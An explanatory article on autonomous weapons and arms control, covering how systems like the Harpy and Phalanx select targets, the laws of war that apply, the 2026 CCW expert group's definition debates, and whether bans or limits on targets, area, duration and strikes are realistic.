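# Restricting or banning autonomous weapons: which is a realistic arms-control goal

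## Autonomous weapons, the laws of war and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator. United Nations documents call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, while campaigners and headline writers call them "killer robots". Radar-guided guns of this sort have defended warships since 1980. Better sensors and machine learning now let armed forces use such weapons against a much wider range of targets, in places where civilians live. Governments disagree about how to respond: some want to ban the weapons, others would limit what armed forces may attack with them, where and for how long, and still others hold that the existing laws of war are enough. Most of the debate has taken place in Geneva, among the parties to a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons.

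### How such a weapon works

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, has the unusually narrow task of attacking air-defence radars. It is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area and destroys itself in the attack. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, describes how an attack works in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Before launch, people decide that active hostile radars are lawful targets, build a library of those radars' signals, and set how close a match must be. An operator then sends the Harpy to an area, possibly without knowing where any radar is. The Harpy orbits, compares the emissions it detects with the library, and dives on a match without anyone approving the strike. If the radar goes silent, the weapon aborts.

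The Harpy's library of radar signals is its target profile, the pattern of sensor data that the weapon treats as a target. Any weapon that finds and strikes its own targets cannot work without one, as the British advocacy group Article 36 argued in *Target profiles* (2020). The pattern may be a radar signal, a heat source or a shape in a camera image. It is always a proxy, so the people who launch the weapon are assuming that whatever matches it is what they want to hit. With a radar signal that assumption is fairly safe, since few civilian objects emit signals like those of an air-defence battery. It is less safe with Rafael's SPICE-250, a guided bomb whose software learns the visual features of a type of target before the strike and compares them with what its camera picks up in flight.

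A remotely piloted drone may take off, navigate and hold its course by itself, but a person watching the video picks the target and releases the weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war, introduced the phrase "critical functions" in 2014 to separate selecting and attacking targets from other tasks that modern weapons do automatically, such as steering or checking themselves for faults.

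Software that recommends targets to people does not itself use force. Israel's Habsora system reportedly cross-references telephone, image and location data, checking for example whether a flagged phone is at a particular address, and passes suggestions to intelligence analysts. Because a person must still decide and a separate weapon must carry out the strike, Habsora is not an autonomous weapon, however many targets it produces. The distinction is less clear in practice. Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that automation sometimes leaves the operator little to do except confirm. A rule on autonomous weapons would not address that problem.

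### What armed forces already have

The best-known autonomous weapon is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed and more than twenty other states have since adopted. During an engagement, it searches for incoming threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them, all without operator input. The Dutch Goalkeeper and the German MANTIS work similarly. These guns have caused little controversy, largely because a missile approaching a warship is almost never a civilian object.

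Anti-radar weapons come in two kinds that look alike from the outside. The American HARM missile homes in on the emissions of a radar that the crew has chosen, while the Harpy finds a radar to attack by itself. The US Defense Department classes weapons like HARM as semi-autonomous because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains, "fire and forget" missiles attack targets that a human has identified. Some older designs fall between these two kinds. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, the Army Tactical Missile System was designed to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over a concentration of enemy armour that an operator had selected. Each submunition would then search for its own vehicle to attack.

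Mines are an awkward case because no operator is present when one goes off, and the victim's own footstep or vehicle triggers it. Sari argues that a typical mine nonetheless does not select targets, since it applies no discriminating criteria and makes no choice between possible targets. States in the Geneva talks have mostly left mines aside for the practical reason that separate rules already cover them.

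Some attack drones can complete a strike after losing their radio link, a capability that jamming in Ukraine has made common. In the simplest version, the operator marks a vehicle on the video and the drone's software tracks it through the last stretch of the flight, so a person has chosen the target. If the software also lets the drone look for another vehicle when it loses the first, the drone is selecting targets. The difference between the two versions may be one software setting.

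A United Nations panel of experts wrote in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions, used against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020, had a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari accepts that this is the most cited example of a weapon running the whole targeting process alone, but finds that the panel's account does not establish that the Kargu-2 did so. Checking intelligence, judging its sources and deciding what is a lawful target take computing power and data that a small munition does not carry. Existing autonomous weapons do the last part of the process, matching what they sense to a profile that people wrote.

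### Three rules of the laws of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), the formal name for the laws of war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Even governments that want no new rules accept this. Three of its rules matter most here.

Distinction obliges an attacker to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from fighters and military objectives, and to direct attacks only at the latter. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move its personnel. The bus is a lawful target only while it does so, but it looks exactly the same to a sensor once it goes back to carrying passengers. Tanks, military radars and warships carry much less risk of such a mistake, because they are military objectives by nature, whatever they are doing.

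Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose a loitering munition correctly finds an enemy radar parked beside a block of flats. The radar is a lawful target, but whether the attack is lawful depends on how much the radar matters that day and how many people are at home. The radar's signal carries no information about either.

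Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to verify the target. Sari gives the example of a mobile rocket launcher. Every army knows that launchers are military objectives, but the duty to verify applies to the specific vehicle a sensor has detected, so somebody has to check whether it is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

An officer firing an ordinary missile can check before launch that the strike is lawful. With an autonomous weapon, the particular target may be unknown until later, and lawyers disagree about what follows. The ICRC holds that users must satisfy themselves, when they activate the weapon, that every strike it may go on to make will be lawful, so it wants tight limits on the targets, area and duration of each use. Sari replies that there is nothing yet to verify at activation, so part of the duty must remain open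 while the weapon is in the air. The weapon must then hand control back to a person, do some of the verifying itself, or be programmed to break off whenever the attack would raise a question it cannot handle. Sari concedes that the first option slows the weapon so much that it defeats its purpose, and that current machines cannot judge proportionality. On either view, an army can most easily defend using an autonomous weapon where the target is unmistakable and civilians are absent. The remaining disagreement is mainly over whether a machine may ever perform part of a legal duty that people owe.

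### The convention and its group of experts

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980. It entered into force in 1983 and now has 128 parties. The convention is mostly a framework, and its rules on weapons are in five protocols covering fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state may join some protocols but not others. States could add a sixth protocol on autonomous weapons.

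CCW meetings decide by consensus. In practice, a proposal passes if no party objects, so one government can block something that all the others support. In November 2026, *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations and that the parties would keep talking until 2028. The rule also helps explain why the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all parties, since none of them can be outvoted. Any agreement the parties reach therefore has at least the acquiescence of the governments most likely to build the weapons.

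The parties discuss the subject in the Group of Governmental Experts, or GGE. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they first took the topic up in 2013, held three informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, and then set up the group, which first met in November 2017. Despite the name, its members are government delegations rather than independent specialists. States outside the treaty, international organisations and campaign groups may also attend.

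The group cannot make law. It reports to the parties, who make the decisions at their annual meetings and at review conferences. In 2023 they instructed it to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a political declaration. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the work that followed. According to the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he told a preparatory meeting for the conference that the work had taken thirty days of formal meetings over three years. The delegations worked from his draft, which they called the rolling text, and adopted the result by consensus on 4 September 2026.

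### The argument over the definition

The 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers any set of weapons and linked equipment that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in to perform those tasks. A system still counts if a human set the parameters of its targets, or if a particular use destroys objects or injures people without killing anyone. The group reserved the right to change the wording later or to exclude certain types of system.

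The qualification about killing was a compromise over the word "lethal". China, India, Russia, Ukraine, the United States and several others wanted to keep the word because it was in the group's mandate. Many other states considered it irrelevant, since IHL does not classify weapons by whether they kill. The word stayed, but the qualification removed most of its effect.

Delegations disagreed more over the word "identify", which appeared in drafts from 2024. In May 2025, In den Bosch removed it, reasoning that selecting a target already involves identifying it. A few delegations then asked for it back, arguing that military targeting treats identification and selection as separate phases and that the shorter wording might cover weapons the group had never meant to discuss. Varella's *Make It or Break It* (2025), an account of that September's session for the disarmament group Reaching Critical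 Will, reports that delegations turned out to mean different things by the word. Some meant recognising, in the field, an object that fits a target profile, while others meant drawing up the profile.

On the latter reading, the definition would cover almost nothing. People compile the Harpy's signal library and set the Phalanx's parameters, so if the rules applied only to weapons that build their own target profiles, they would exclude both, along with practically every other autonomous weapon now in service. The ICRC gave the same warning at the session and proposed defining identification as scanning an area and matching what is there against a predetermined profile. The December text restored "identify" without that definition and relied on the sentence about human-set parameters to keep such weapons covered. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining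 Concerns*, recorded that a few observers thought the sentence inadequate. It seems sufficient, though, because if a weapon stays within the definition when a human sets its target parameters, the definition can hardly require the weapon to set them itself. Sari, who counts at least five senses of "identify" in the group's records, would still drop the word, because people always do some of the identifying before launch and the verb invites governments to argue about which part counts.

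Other delegations had the opposite fear, that the definition would cover ordinary homing missiles. In den Bosch responded in the first half of 2026 by excluding cases where the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. This exclusion takes the HARM out of the definition but leaves the Harpy in. It also started a new dispute, which the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the final session, records at length. Ireland objected that an operator's judgement about a group of targets becomes more outdated the longer and further the weapon travels, so a weapon could roam for hours and still fall outside the rules. Bangladesh wanted the phrase "group of specific targets", to make clear that a human had chosen each one.

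By the group's last evening, the wording had changed from "can" to "is capable of". Before the adoption, in den Bosch read a set of understandings into the record, which is preserved in an automatic United Nations transcript. The words "is capable of", he said, apply to everything that follows them. What a system was designed for and what its primary function is make no difference, and the group had considered proposals to take these into account but not adopted them. Otherwise, a manufacturer could build a drone with a human-approval step and an optional mode without it, describe the approval step as the main function, and keep the drone outside the rules.

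He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A category of targets, within which the system works out which objects to attack, does not qualify for the exclusion. Submunitions released over a tank column that officers have located would therefore fall outside the definition, but would fall inside it if sent to look for any tanks in a valley. This is a little awkward for a test of capability, because the munition is identical in both cases and only the order differs. The understanding he read out contains no time limit either, so it does not answer Ireland's objection.

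A broad definition was easier to accept because it bans nothing by itself. France and several other delegations had argued in 2025 for keeping it broad, and pointed out that separate paragraphs would specify which of the covered weapons to ban.

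## What banning, restricting and "realistic" mean

The definition the group adopted in September 2026 settles which weapons a rule would cover but not what the rule would be. Proposals for the rule are more varied than the choice between a ban and regulation that headlines usually present, and some of them overlap.

### The options

A full ban would forbid every weapon that meets the definition, in all circumstances, and would normally extend to developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring it. Read literally, it would remove the Phalanx gun from warships, and a proposal that exempts such guns is not a full ban. Before the review conference, the ICRC wrote in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* that the aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons" but to stop the most unacceptable ones.

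A class ban forbids one kind of autonomous weapon outright. The usual candidates are unpredictable systems and systems aimed at people. A system is unpredictable if its users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC compares using such a system to firing blind, and names weapons that incorporate machine learning and certain swarms as likely examples. Systems aimed at people, called anti-personnel autonomous weapons, have target profiles that represent human beings. The draft that went to the group's final session did not ban them. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog in December 2026, urged states to return to the idea of banning them.

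Limits on use leave the weapon in service but restrict how an armed force may use it. The ICRC would allow attacks only on objects that are military objectives by nature, and only where no civilians are present. It would also cap the area, duration and number of strikes, and require that a person be able to intervene where feasible.

Duties of process govern how a state prepares and checks a weapon, and do not directly restrict what it may attack. The oldest is legal review, which Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires of its parties. They must determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The group's December 2025 draft added testing, operator training, and a fresh review after any change that significantly affects how the weapon picks its targets. A weakness is that the government that wants the weapon also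 reviews it, and the draft only encouraged states to exchange their review practices voluntarily. The ICRC believes that rigorous reviews should already produce many of the limits it wants, but it considers them insufficient, partly because governments disagree about what existing law requires.

The two-tier approach bans some autonomous weapons and limits the use of the rest. It has wide support, but proposals differ on which weapons to ban. The ICRC would ban unpredictable and anti-personnel systems. Article 36 would ban systems that target people and any system that does not allow meaningful human control. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 prohibited only weapons that cannot be used lawfully, which existing law already forbids. Two governments can therefore both endorse the two-tier approach and still disagree about whether an army may use autonomous drones to attack infantry.

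The remaining option is to add no new rules and keep existing law, including its ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. Russia took this position at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, the Russian delegate saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control.

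### Four weapons under each option

Four weapons show where the options differ:

- a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, such as the Phalanx;
- a loitering munition that searches a battlefield for radars, such as the Harpy;
- a drone that completes its attack on a vehicle after jamming has cut the link to its operator;
- a small drone that searches an area for people by matching camera images.

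If the jammed drone can only follow the vehicle its operator marked, it falls outside the adopted definition, so none of the options affects it. The table therefore covers the version whose software can look for another vehicle. "Limits on use" means the ICRC's list, and "two-tier approach" means the ICRC's version of that approach.

| Option | Ship's missile-defence gun | Anti-radar munition | Drone that can choose another vehicle | Drone that hunts people |
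|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Forbids it | Forbids it | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Ban on unpredictable systems | Allows it | Allows it if users can foresee what will match its signal library | Depends on how well users can predict its choices | Depends on how well users can predict its choices |
| Ban on systems aimed at people | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it, even with people in the vehicle | Forbids it |
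| Limits on use | Allows it, much as navies use it now | Allows it for a set area and time, away from civilians | Allows it against tanks, within the same limits; forbids it against ordinary trucks | Forbids its use, since only objects are permitted targets |
| Duties of process | Allows it after review and testing | Allows it after review and testing | Allows it after review and testing, repeated after major software changes | Allows it if the state's own reviewers approve |
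| Two-tier approach | Allows it within limits | Allows it within limits | Allows it against tanks, within limits | Forbids it |
| No new rules | Allows it | Allows it if the commander can judge the harm around each radar | Allows it if the commander can expect only lawful targets to match | Has no specific ban; the ICRC sees a significant risk of violations in any realistic use |

Only a full ban would remove the ship's gun, so anyone proposing one has to explain what navies would do instead. The options differ most in how they treat the drone that hunts people, so a new rule could change the most there.

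The jammed drone is harder to classify because armies travel in ordinary trucks as well as tanks. Like the borrowed bus, an ordinary truck is a lawful target only while soldiers are using it, and the ICRC's limit would forbid autonomous weapons from attacking it even then.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still allow some that kill people, since a drone that destroys a tank can also kill its crew. The ban would apply only when the target profile represents a person. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines works similarly, covering mines designed to be set off by a person but not anti-vehicle mines.

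### Why "ban or regulate" is partly a false choice

A rule against ever using autonomous weapons on people both limits targets and bans a class of weapon. The Group of Governmental Experts' draft of July 2024 included a duty to limit the types of targets a system can engage. The advocacy group Article 36 treated a prohibition on targeting people as part of that duty in its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024*.

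The ICRC's August 2026 proposals contain both a ban and a restriction. One paragraph would forbid states to "develop and use" systems that people trigger or whose target profile represents people. Another would restrict the use of autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, which would already rule out using them against soldiers. The ban adds a prohibition on development, so a state could not build such a weapon and keep it in reserve.

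The main practical difference between a ban and a limit is whether an army may own the weapons. Under a limit, an army may own ten thousand drones capable of hunting people if it promises to use them only on armoured vehicles, and it has to keep that promise even when the war is going badly. A ban tries to ensure that the drones do not exist. A ban has less of an advantage if the same drone can attack either vehicles or people depending on its software, because the ban then applies mostly to developing a trained image-recognition model.

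Unpredictability raises a similar problem because it depends partly on where the weapon is. Software that behaves as expected over open sea may be unreliable in a town full of unfamiliar vehicles. The ICRC therefore recommends prohibiting systems whose design prevents anyone from sufficiently understanding their effects, and also prohibiting the use of any system whose effects the user cannot foresee well enough. The second rule is worded as a prohibition but works as a limit on use, since the same weapon may be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. The December 2025 draft contained a similar pair of prohibitions.

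Bans can also contain limits. The Convention on Cluster Munitions is a ban, but its definition of a cluster munition excludes certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object and can destroy or deactivate itself. Its drafters separated forbidden weapons from permitted ones using the same kinds of criteria that a regulator would use.

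It is more informative to ask which targets and circumstances a rule excludes, and whether it covers making the weapon or only using it.

### What a rule contains and how far it binds

Whether a rule bans or restricts a weapon is separate from whether the rule is legally binding. The CCW's 1996 amended protocol on mines permits mines but restricts them, for instance by requiring fencing and monitoring and by limiting how long they stay active. Those restrictions bind every state that joined the protocol. A group of governments could also issue a political declaration that they will never build anti-personnel autonomous weapons. This would be a ban, but a state that broke it would not be breaching a treaty.

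A text's wording does not reliably show whether it is legally binding. The December 2025 draft used "it is prohibited" several times, but it was a list of possible elements, not a treaty. Its prohibitions bind states only because the laws of war already contain them.

The draft used weaker verbs for newer content. It used "prohibited" and "must" almost entirely for things that existing law already requires, such as not attacking civilians and investigating possible violations. It used "should" for limits on the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and for self-destruct mechanisms and understandable controls for operators.

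In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group's March session, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for the words "in addition to their legal obligations" to be removed from the opening line on testing and review. Those words make the duties that follow look like good practice beyond what the law requires. The coalition wanted the text to become a legally binding instrument.

A stronger verb does not necessarily create new duties either. The wording on legal review changed from "should" in December 2025 to "must" by the last evening of the talks in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate of Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, then stated that "must" reflected only existing obligations, that it applied to each state only as far as that state's own obligations went, and that each state would conduct legal reviews accordingly. On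 this reading, Turkey accepted the word without taking on a new duty.

The legal form is still unsettled. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the parties are to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules.

### Four tests of "realistic"

Diplomats sometimes call a rule realistic when they mean only that enough governments would sign it, but governments can sign a rule that has no effect on any war. It helps to separate four questions.

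One test of a realistic goal is whether the states that build the weapons would accept it. A treaty binds only the states that join, so a rule that every government without an arms industry supports may still have no effect on the weapons. Acceptance also comes in degrees, because letting a text pass is much easier than ratifying a protocol. In September 2026, Russia welcomed the group's report in the same statement in which it rejected additional restrictions.

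*Could armed forces keep to it in war?* A rule might require that a person always be able to call off the weapon. A ship's crew can do that, but the operator of a jammed drone cannot. The ICRC's fallback is that a weapon nobody can supervise must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. If drones had to do so as soon as they lost contact, the enemy could stop every one by jamming it, and an army under pressure would probably abandon the rule. A rule that the drone may pursue only the vehicle its operator marked would hamper the army much less, because a jammed drone could still finish the attack.

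A breach is easier to notice under some rules than others. If a state promises to use autonomous weapons only against military equipment, a burnt-out civilian bus is evidence of a breach, although the state may still reply that a human pilot made the mistake. If it promises only that a human will select each target, the wreckage of an autonomous drone may look the same as that of a piloted one.

*Would the proposed rule forbid something that existing law allows?* A ban on autonomous weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians would not, because such weapons are already illegal. A rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature would, because the law now also permits attacks on civilian objects in military use, such as a requisitioned truck or a hotel full of troops. A ban on anti-personnel systems would too, since enemy soldiers are generally lawful targets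 and nothing in existing law specifically forbids a machine from selecting them.

The tests of acceptance and added restraint are hard to pass together. A government that builds these weapons already considers itself bound by the laws of war, so a text that repeats those laws requires nothing new of it. A text that goes further removes an option the government may have spent years paying for. Where decisions need consensus, the government with the most to lose can block the added restraints.

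Earlier drafts restricted the types of objects that states could attack, but that restriction was gone by July 2026. The ICRC asked for it to be restored so that the text would not "merely restate" existing law. Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The United States had resisted a new standard of human control and, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, wanted the group to set out existing requirements in detail instead.

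The American argument has some merit, because lawyers disagree about what the existing rules demand, and a detailed restatement can narrow what a government may plausibly call lawful. On the ICRC's view of what users must settle at activation, tight limits on area and duration mostly follow from current law, and writing them down adds clarity, but on Sari's view the same limits would forbid uses that are lawful today. One government can therefore read a treaty sentence as a restatement while another reads it as a new restriction, which sometimes makes agreement easier. To guard against the text being read as a restatement, Turkey said that accepting it did not mean accepting that it reflects settled customary law.

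States can also agree to give up something lawful if they do not much want it. They banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had fielded them. The ICRC similarly argues for restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, because armed forces mostly use them that way already, but it also reports that the range of targets is widening. Such a limit would not affect a navy that uses autonomous weapons only to shoot down missiles, but an army that has started building drones to hunt trucks would have to give them up.

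## How limits on targets, place, time and human control would work

Limits on use all address the gap between activating an autonomous weapon and its strike. The ICRC treats an attack as beginning at activation, much as the 1996 mines protocol applies the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine. The ICRC wants users to be satisfied, when they activate a weapon, that every possible strike will be lawful. No user can be sure of that if the possible strikes are endlessly varied, so each limit rules some of them out.

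The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS set limits on targets, area, duration and number of attacks, but gave no figures for them. It also barred the weapon from changing its own mission and called for a means of switching it off. All these measures were still in the draft that went to the final session, according to Human Rights Watch's statement to that session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

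Two invented battles help show what the limits would do. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes a war between two fictional states, Alpha and Beta. UNIDIR (2026) had announced the collection as a "field manual", and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists four workshops during the September session at which delegates could work through the scenarios. The scenarios include legal questions but deliberately no answers.

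In one scenario, Alpha wants to destroy a Beta supply convoy moving at night through farmland, on a road that civilian traffic is also using. The convoy has two armoured escorts, two military cargo trucks and an unknown number of commercial vehicles. One of the commercial vehicles is carrying specialised munitions or air-defence parts, but Alpha cannot tell which. The other scenario is an assault on trenches and bunkers in foggy mountains, hours from the nearest settlement.

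### Only objects that are military by nature

The law lets armies attack tanks and other objects that are military by nature, as well as objects that become military objectives through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC's examples of the second group are a hill, a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, and a hotel temporarily housing troops. In every case the object must contribute effectively to the enemy's military action, and destroying it must offer a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time.

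The ICRC argues that autonomous weapons should be confined to objects that are military by nature, because a target's legal status has to hold from activation until the strike. A tank's contribution to the enemy's war effort changes little from one hour to the next, whereas a bus borrowed by the military is a target only because of how it is being used. Objects that are targets because of their intended future use are harder still, since somebody has to infer what the enemy is planning, and the clues vary too much to write into a target profile.

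A target's appearance also matters. The ICRC points out that a military submarine's signature is unlikely to match a merchant ship's, whereas a weapon looking for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over will also find similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A lorry built for the army is arguably military by nature but can still look civilian, as in one variant of the convoy scenario, where Beta's cargo trucks resemble commercial freight vehicles. The ICRC's list of typical military vehicles includes tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships but no lorries, so a treaty would have to settle how to classify them.

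The convoy shows which military options the limit would remove. Alpha most wants to destroy the commercial lorry carrying the munitions. Munitions are military by nature, but the weapon can detect only the lorry, which is a target by use. Alpha could therefore send an autonomous weapon after the armoured escorts, but a person would have to deal with the lorry. In the main version of the scenario, Alpha loses little by this, because it does not know which lorry to hit and has authority to attack only positively identified military objectives. In a more favourable variant, surveillance has identified the lorry. A weapon that follows that lorry falls outside the definition, so the limit does not apply. The limit does prevent Alpha from sending weapons to search for supply lorries in general, an option that an army whose radio links keep failing may badly want.

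Even a tank can stop being a lawful target. If Alpha's soldiers capture one of Beta's and drive it back towards their own lines, Alpha gains nothing by destroying it, but it still matches the profile, so the weapon would attack it with Alpha's soldiers inside. If Beta captures one of Alpha's tanks, a profile written for Beta's models will not match it. The ICRC claims only that the status of such objects is more stable, which is why it also wants limits on area and time. The December draft restricted use to "military objects", a looser phrase that would let a government argue that the hotel full of troops counts.

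### No attacks triggered by people

The ICRC's argument for banning anti-personnel autonomous weapons concerns soldiers as much as civilians. It is unlawful to attack fighters who are surrendering or whose wounds have left them defenceless, and a lawful target can become a protected person within seconds. There is no agreed way to surrender, and the ICRC notes that some states read a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle and raising both hands may look much like one about to shoulder it and fire. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy line to get medical help. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and whether they are doing so can depend on motive. A civilian stealing weapons from a military base is a lawful target during the theft if the aim is to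 help the enemy but not if it is personal gain, and the two thefts would look the same on camera.

The ICRC adds that an army using such weapons in swarms or otherwise on a large scale could violate the ban on denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

The trench assault is a demanding test of this argument because no civilians are present. Alpha wants to attack a battalion in its trenches and the anti-armour teams covering the approach. If it used artillery instead, the shells could not recognise a surrender either. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest asking in every scenario whether an autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one used for the same effect. For a few minutes of fire against an occupied trench, it might. The autonomous weapon compares less well as the fight goes on, because gunners can stop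 when an observer reports that the defenders have given up, while munitions still searching the trench will keep finding people, more and more of them wounded. One variant of the scenario also places a small medical post among the troops. The legal argument is therefore strongest against weapons that keep searching after the first assault, and a complete ban on targeting people goes further than that argument alone requires.

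The ICRC also supports the wider rule because governments that own anti-personnel autonomous weapons might use them in policing, where human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Another reason is that armed groups and criminals might acquire them. A ban on developing the weapons would reduce both risks, whereas limits on how armies use them in battle would do little about either.

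A crew standing beside its gun is a hard case for both of the ICRC's rules. A weapon may attack the gun even if the explosion kills the soldiers, as with a tank and its crew. But if the crew members have stepped back with their hands up, the weapon still detects a gun. Proportionality does not obviously protect them, because it weighs harm to civilians.

A manufacturer could also exploit the distinction between people and objects. A target profile for shoulder-fired missile launchers represents an object, but someone is always holding the launcher when it is in use. A profile for rifles would cover almost every soldier on the battlefield. The ICRC's proposed ban also covers systems triggered by a person's presence, which might include a weapon that seeks rifles, but negotiators would need to state whether each of these weapons is allowed.

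### Area and duration

Limits on area and duration reduce the number of protected people and objects a weapon can encounter and help keep the user's information up to date. The simple model below shows how much these limits can matter, using illustrative numbers that do not describe any real weapon.

Expected wrongful attacks = density of protected objects per km² per hour × area × hours × chance of a false match

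Protected objects here are civilian vehicles and anything else the law forbids attacking. A density of 0.5 means that one new protected object comes into the weapon's view in each square kilometre every two hours. At that density, if the weapon searches 100 km² for 10 hours, 500 protected objects will come into view. If it misidentifies 2% of them as targets, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 10. If it searches 4 km² for half an hour with the same error rate, one protected object will come into view and the expected number is 0.02, or on average one wrongful attack in every fifty missions.

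Both missions use the same software. To achieve the same 500-fold improvement on the large mission through better recognition alone, the manufacturer would have to cut the false-match rate from 2% to 0.004%, or one error in 25,000. Verifying that rate would take a very large number of realistic trials. A commander can reduce the mission area without improving the software or running those trials.

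The ICRC's limit on situations would confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians, which would bring another term in the formula, civilian density, close to zero. The trench scenario satisfies this limit, but the convoy scenario does not.

Limits on search area and time require the user to know more before launch. A weapon that searches 4 km² for half an hour is useless unless the user already has a good idea where the enemy is, and an operator may choose a loitering munition because that information is missing. Beta's convoy travels at irregular times, so a half-hour window could close before it arrives. Alpha could wait and launch later, but its surveillance keeps losing the convoy behind terrain and other traffic, and cloud is closing in.

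Even a small area can be dangerous for civilians if traffic there is heavy. Alpha plans to strike at a canal bridge because the convoy has to slow down and bunch up there, but civilian vehicles cross the same bridge. If their density is 20 per km² per hour instead of 0.5, the expected number of wrongful attacks on the small mission is 0.8, forty times as many. A rule that limits only the area would not account for this. Neither would the December draft's requirement of a "defined perimeter", which could enclose an entire province.

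### The number of attacks, and what happens when targets are scarce

A drone with one warhead can attack only once. On the 100 km² mission it could therefore make at most one wrongful attack, although over ten hours it would almost certainly meet something that falsely matched its target profile. A commander who launches ten such drones could still expect about ten wrongful attacks if no real targets turn up. A limit on attacks therefore has to apply to the whole operation, and the ICRC wants a cap on strikes "in a single operation".

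Lawyers disagree, however, about what counts as a single attack. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack. It lets a user consider the military advantage of several strikes together only if they belong to one finite plan, as when loitering munitions attack several radars to breach an air-defence system. Without such a rule, a government could describe a week of scattered strikes as one attack and weigh all the civilian harm against the advantage of the whole campaign.

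A low cap on engagements would endanger people who rely on some defensive weapons. A ship's anti-missile gun limited to two engagements could not protect the crew from a third missile. A treaty would probably have to set different caps for different weapons, or let commanders choose the number.

A commander choosing a cap could start from the number of targets believed to be in the area. Suppose a weapon detects 90% of real targets and falsely matches 2% of everything else. If it examines 100 objects and 5 are real targets, it will on average attack 4.5 of them. It will also attack 1.9 of the 95 others. About 70% of its attacks are then correct, so nearly one in three hits the wrong thing, even though the weapon makes a mistake with only one protected object in fifty. The proportion depends heavily on how common real targets are:

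| Real targets among 100 objects | Correct attacks | Wrongful attacks | Share of attacks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 1.0 | 98% |
| 20 | 18 | 1.6 | 92% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 31% |

A manufacturer could truthfully report that 98% of the weapon's attacks were correct on a test range where half the objects were tanks, but the same weapon would be wrong more often than right on a road with one tank among 99 other vehicles. The proportion of correct attacks can also fall during a mission, because the weapon destroys real targets while new civilian traffic keeps arriving. Capping the number of attacks at about the number of known targets stops the weapon before that proportion falls furthest. Limiting the area helps most when the user draws it around a formation that scouts have located, because this raises the proportion of real targets as well as reducing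 the number of protected objects.

The user can also demand a closer match before the weapon attacks. If 5 of 100 objects were real targets, and a stricter setting reduced detection to 60% and false matches to 0.2%, about 94% of attacks would be against real targets. But the weapon would fail to detect two in every five targets, which an army under attack may not accept.

In the model, each false match is independent of the others, but real errors can come in groups. If the software mistakes one type of delivery van for a rocket launcher, it will probably do so for every van of that type, on every drone that runs it. The average number of wrongful attacks stays the same, but there may be none for weeks, and then the weapons may destroy a whole column of refugees.

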